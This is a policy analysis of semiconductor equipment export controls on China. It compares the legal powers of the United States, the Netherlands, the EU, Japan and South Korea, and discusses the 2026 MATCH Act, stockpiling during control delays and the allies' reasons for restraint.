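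This can't be the whole explanation. South Korea belonged to all four regimes, and its amended Foreign Trade Act had given it a clear legal basis for such controls since August 2024. Yet most of the exempt European countries had never used their own powers to control chipmaking equipment. The difference was probably that Japan and the Netherlands were major producers that had already acted, while South Korea had a sizeable equipment industry and had not. Allen and Goldston report that American officials had found South Korea's controls not to be equivalent.

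A country outside the 33 can still qualify for individual machines. To meet the rule's definition of "equivalent", it must have the machine on its own control list and review licence applications under the same policy as the United States. The second condition is hard to meet because American officials refuse most applications to supply advanced Chinese factories by default. The Dutch government promised to judge applications case by case, and Allen and Goldston cite a Reuters report of July 2023 that Japan would not refuse by default either. Japan and the Netherlands might have failed the test the agency set for South Korea if it had not exempted them by name.

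South Korea has since met the first condition for some equipment through the 900-series entries on its strategic list, and the July 2026 proposal would add more. The second condition depends on how South Korean officials decide, so no list entry can satisfy it.

Even in December 2024, South Korea was better off than countries with weaker ties to Washington. Under the version of the rule for marked companies, South Korean exporters needed an American licence for only one group of machines, and only if their own government had no equivalent controls on them. American officials would judge an application case by case if an exempt foreign machine could do the same job, unless the customer's entry on the Entity List specified otherwise. A South Korean manufacturer could therefore argue that refusing it a licence would give the sale to a Japanese rival.

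The exemption for advanced machines depends on where the exporter is. A Japanese company shipping from a plant in Malaysia does not qualify unless Malaysia has equivalent controls. No company with a Chinese parent qualifies, wherever it operates.

### The MATCH Act: 150 days to align

On 13 April 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a stricter test, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). A House version was already in circulation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 22 April. The chairman argued that without these chipmaking tools China could not make its own chips, probably for years.

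FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, describes a bill that would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that supply chipmaking tools 150 days to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to extend US jurisdiction to all of their tools built with American technology.

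The agency would lose much of its discretion under the bill. Under the 2024 rule, it could exempt the Netherlands by name and overlook differences in licensing policy. The bill would require officials to compare Dutch restrictions with American ones. The comparison would cover the servicing of machines as well as exports, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

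150 days (about 21 weeks) is enough time to adopt list-based controls. Japan took 16 weeks from publishing its draft to bringing its 2023 controls into force, South Korea took 12 weeks for its 21 items, and a Dutch extension took effect five days after the minister signed it. A broad control on services would probably require new legislation, at least in the EU, and that could take years.

The Dutch government has campaigned against the bill. It considers such reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He said the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if Congress adopted it.

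The Dutch mainly wanted to keep the bill out of Congress's annual defence bill. Sjoerdsma said that linking the two had made adoption much more likely. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the proposal "extremely unwise", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that draws on Reuters. The French president, speaking beside him in Paris, called for European solidarity with any member state under economic pressure.

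The next day the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed for three export control bills. These apparently include the MATCH Act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, had reported a move to put three such measures into the defence bill in July. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not published the final package.

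### Controls beyond the lists

Even allies with identical lists would lack most of the American toolkit. Kevin Wolf, the export control lawyer and former Commerce Department official, made this point to the Senate Banking Committee in February 2023, before Japan or the Netherlands had published any rules. Allen and Goldston quote his testimony on the reported deal between the three countries. Wolf expected it to leave three gaps:

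- Dutch and Japanese citizens could go on helping Chinese factories to make advanced chips.
- No ally would restrict named buyers as the United States did through its Entity List.
- No ally would have controls aimed specifically at the production of chipmaking equipment in China.

Japanese and Dutch companies would therefore still be able to sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not. Wolf was right about the rules that followed. Allen and Goldston compared the allies' powers in detail two years later and found much the same gaps. The table adds later changes and shows which powers each government could use against Chinese chipmakers in late 2026.

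| Control | United States | Netherlands and EU | Japan | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items on no regime list | Yes | Yes, by national list or with all 27 governments agreed | Yes | Yes, if other countries control them too |
| Use in advanced chip production | Yes | No; the catch-all covers weapons, some military uses and surveillance | No; the catch-all covers weapons | No; the catch-all covers weapons |
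| Named buyers | Entity List | Only through sanctions | List of buyers linked to weapons | List based on UN sanctions |
| Services by citizens and companies | Yes, for advanced chip production | Only for weapons and some military uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Licence rule naming China | Yes | Possible in national law, not used for chips | Possible by cabinet order, not used for chips | Arguable, not used for chips |
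| Goods made in other countries | Foreign direct product rule | No | No | No |

#### End uses

The American end-use control can cover even an ordinary pump for an advanced Chinese chip factory. Allied catch-all controls could cover the same pump only if it were linked to weapons or another use they name. Finland's national rule on unlisted items that could endanger national security comes closest to the American approach.

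Wolf's point about making equipment in China concerns the companies that supply toolmakers. A Chinese company trying to build its own lithography machine needs lenses, lasers and precision parts. In December 2024 the United States widened its control on this trade, so that exporters need a licence to send anything on the American control list to a Chinese company for developing or producing a broad range of chipmaking tools. The Dutch order of 2023 covers parts only if they are specially designed for a listed machine. Allen and Goldston cite a March 2024 Bloomberg report that American officials asked Germany to stop the optics company Carl Zeiss from shipping components for advanced chip production to China, and that the German government was reluctant.

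#### Named buyers

Allied governments have no Entity List, but they can still block the sale of a listed machine to a particular customer, because the licence application names the customer and the licensing office can refuse it. The lack of a list matters mainly for the other goods a chip factory buys, such as materials, general-purpose parts and older machines, because exporters don't apply for licences to sell them.

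The United States has listed Huawei, the memory manufacturer YMTC, the toolmaker Naura and many others. Allen and Goldston found in March 2025 that no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI or chip companies in this way. The EU has no end-user controls and has to use sanctions instead. Japan added 42 organisations to its list in January 2025, but it lists organisations for suspected connections with weapons, so making advanced processors would not be enough to put a company on the list.

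#### Services

An ally without a services control can restrict repairs only partly. The Dutch licence requirement covers specially designed parts and technology, and the Dutch government reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for its systems in China. But a Dutch engineer who brought no controlled parts or technology would still be free to help with repairs.

Governments can also restrict people through other laws, as South Korea does with its industrial technology law. Taiwan requires a review before people who work on core technologies travel to China. But a Taiwanese research institute found in August 2024 that engineers in Taiwan had been working remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain, which used their expertise to design restricted AI chips. The travel control did not stop them because they did not have to go to China. The US services control depends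 on what a person is helping to do, regardless of where they are.

#### Country-wide rules

Allen and Goldston consider the lack of China-wide controls a serious weakness. Before October 2022, the United States blocked advanced chips for customers with open links to the Chinese military but allowed sales to commercial companies, and shell companies passed the chips on. Allen and Goldston expect allied controls to face the same kind of diversion.

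The comparison is only partly fair. Japanese and Dutch list-based controls apply to every customer in China, including shell companies, so officials see each application and can reject it. But these controls lack a rule that officials will normally refuse. A government could adopt such a policy without changing its list or naming China in its law, but its officials would have to be willing to refuse exports to ordinary commercial factories.

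German officials told Allen and Goldston that a restriction on one country has to take the form of sanctions. But Germany's national list requires licences for heavy trucks going to Iran and North Korea, which suggests otherwise.

#### Goods made in other countries

No ally can control exports of a machine that its companies build in another country on the sole ground that the technology came from home. Allen and Goldston illustrate the danger with Japan's chemical controls. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began requiring individual licences to export fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals there. A World Bank analysis published in February 2023 found that Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea. The move was legal, and the firms' South Korean customers kept their supply.

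The case is good evidence that companies will move to avoid a control if they can, but weaker evidence about chipmaking equipment. The Japanese firms already had subsidiaries next to their customers, and a plant for purifying chemicals is probably easier to duplicate than a lithography machine factory, which depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers. Japan also learned to guard against such moves. Its 2023 controls cover the technology for making the listed machines as well as the machines themselves, so a company that wanted to build them abroad would first need permission to send the designs.

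### What the delay cost

American suppliers had to stop restricted sales within two weeks of the US rule of October 2022. Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after the rule, and the Dutch controls after nearly eleven months. South Korea's first large addition to its control list came after almost 29 months, and the EU's common entries after 37.

Chinese factories used the time to buy chipmaking equipment, in what Allen and Goldston call a massive stockpiling effort. They cite a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China's imports of this equipment rose 72%, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

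The timing supports them. Japan had published its exact specifications at the end of March 2023, and the Netherlands published its own in its official gazette on 30 June, so Chinese buyers could look up which machines would soon need a licence and order those first. But some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. The customs figures include equipment that neither government planned to restrict, and Chinese companies were expanding their production of older chips. The figures also compare only two months in each year, and import values do not show how many of the machines were suitable for advanced chips.

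Legal procedure contributed more to stockpiling than to the overall delay. Public comments, advance notice and publication in a gazette took up less than half of Japan's 41 weeks, but buyers knew during those weeks what was coming. The American agency gave no such warning because it asked for comments only after publishing its rule. To prevent stockpiling, an allied government would need a way to do the same or would have to block shipments during the notice period, but it could not do that for an item that was still unlisted.

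### Law or political will

The US chip industry and Wolf maintained that allied laws covered little beyond the multilateral regime lists. American chip companies had reason to stress this, because they would lose sales to foreign rivals if the United States acted alone. But showing that the allies could act would have served the same interest, so that interest alone is no reason to doubt the industry's reading of the law.

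Allen and Goldston reply that Japan and the Netherlands controlled unlisted equipment under existing powers, so a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the delay. They leave open whether poor American diplomacy or weak political will among the allies explains the rest.

Allen and Goldston's argument is stronger for the Japanese and Dutch lists, because both governments spent more time deciding and negotiating than on formal legal steps. Their conclusion fits South Korea less well. By their own account, its old Foreign Trade Act allowed the minister to list only items that the regimes had agreed by consensus. If they are right, South Korea lacked the power to match the American lists until August 2024, and the industry's view was correct for almost two years. Even if the old Act could be read more broadly, the minister would have been taking a legal risk.

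Everyone agrees that allied laws provide less for the other kinds of control, but they disagree about what that proves. The American services control is the most revealing case, because it had no explicit basis in statute either and depended on linking chip production to weapons of mass destruction. A Japanese or Dutch minister could have applied the same reasoning to the similar services controls in allied law, but no ally tried. The courts might have rejected it, given the narrow reading of trade restrictions in the Nikkoten case and the proportionality test in Werner and Leifer.

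The same is largely true of end-use controls in Europe. Finland based its broad control on Article 9, which every member state can use. The Dutch government could arguably use it to require licences for any dual-use item going to an advanced Chinese chip factory, provided it could defend the measure as proportionate. Blacklisting named Chinese chip companies outright would be harder for the EU, because it would require either sanctions agreed by all 27 governments or a new regulation.

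Legal limits have also become a weaker explanation for why allies have not matched US controls. In October 2022, governments had to use the statutes they had. In the four years since, they have been able to ask their parliaments for more powers, as South Korea did for its list. Japan amended its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act in June 2026 but did not change the article on goods. A power missing from a national statute now mostly reflects what that government wanted, although a single EU member state still cannot rewrite EU law.

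### The allies' reasons for restraint

Trade was South Korea's most obvious reason to hold back. Roughly 60% of its chip exports went to customers in China in 2022, worth about $66 billion, although that includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble their products there. SK Hynix and Samsung invested more than $20 billion in Chinese plants in 2020 and 2021. Allen and Goldston attribute the country's caution to its dependence on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation.

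Allies considering new controls had reason to fear that China might retaliate against their manufacturers. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Dutch alignment with the United States would "not be without consequences". Since 2020 China has passed laws that let it restrict exports, blacklist foreign companies and punish those who comply with foreign sanctions. In December 2024 it banned exports of certain critical minerals to the United States.

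The allies also differed with the United States over the purpose of the controls, which created a legal problem. In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said America was a couple of years ahead of China in chip design and AI, and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Allied statutes do not list keeping a technological lead among their grounds for control. A minister who cited that aim when refusing a licence would have invited a legal challenge.

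European governments also objected to American rules that apply outside the United States. Sjoerdsma called Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act "a matter of national interest" and objected to unilateral measures that undermine Dutch sovereignty over national security, Xinhua reports. Ten Dutch lawmakers asked their government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial parts. The Netherlands does not object to export controls as such, having widened its own several times.

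The Dutch had their own security reasons for doing so. In October 2020 an internal defence ministry memo concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to have to defend itself one day against advanced weapons. The memo also cited an emphatic American appeal not to sell EUV machines to China. The year before, the first Trump administration had reportedly shown Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers, and the Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China. Such persuasion is harder when American policy looks inconsistent. In December 2026, while Congress was considering whether to force allies to stop selling machines, the United States was still allowing Nvidia's H200 processors into China case by case, as Faisal notes.
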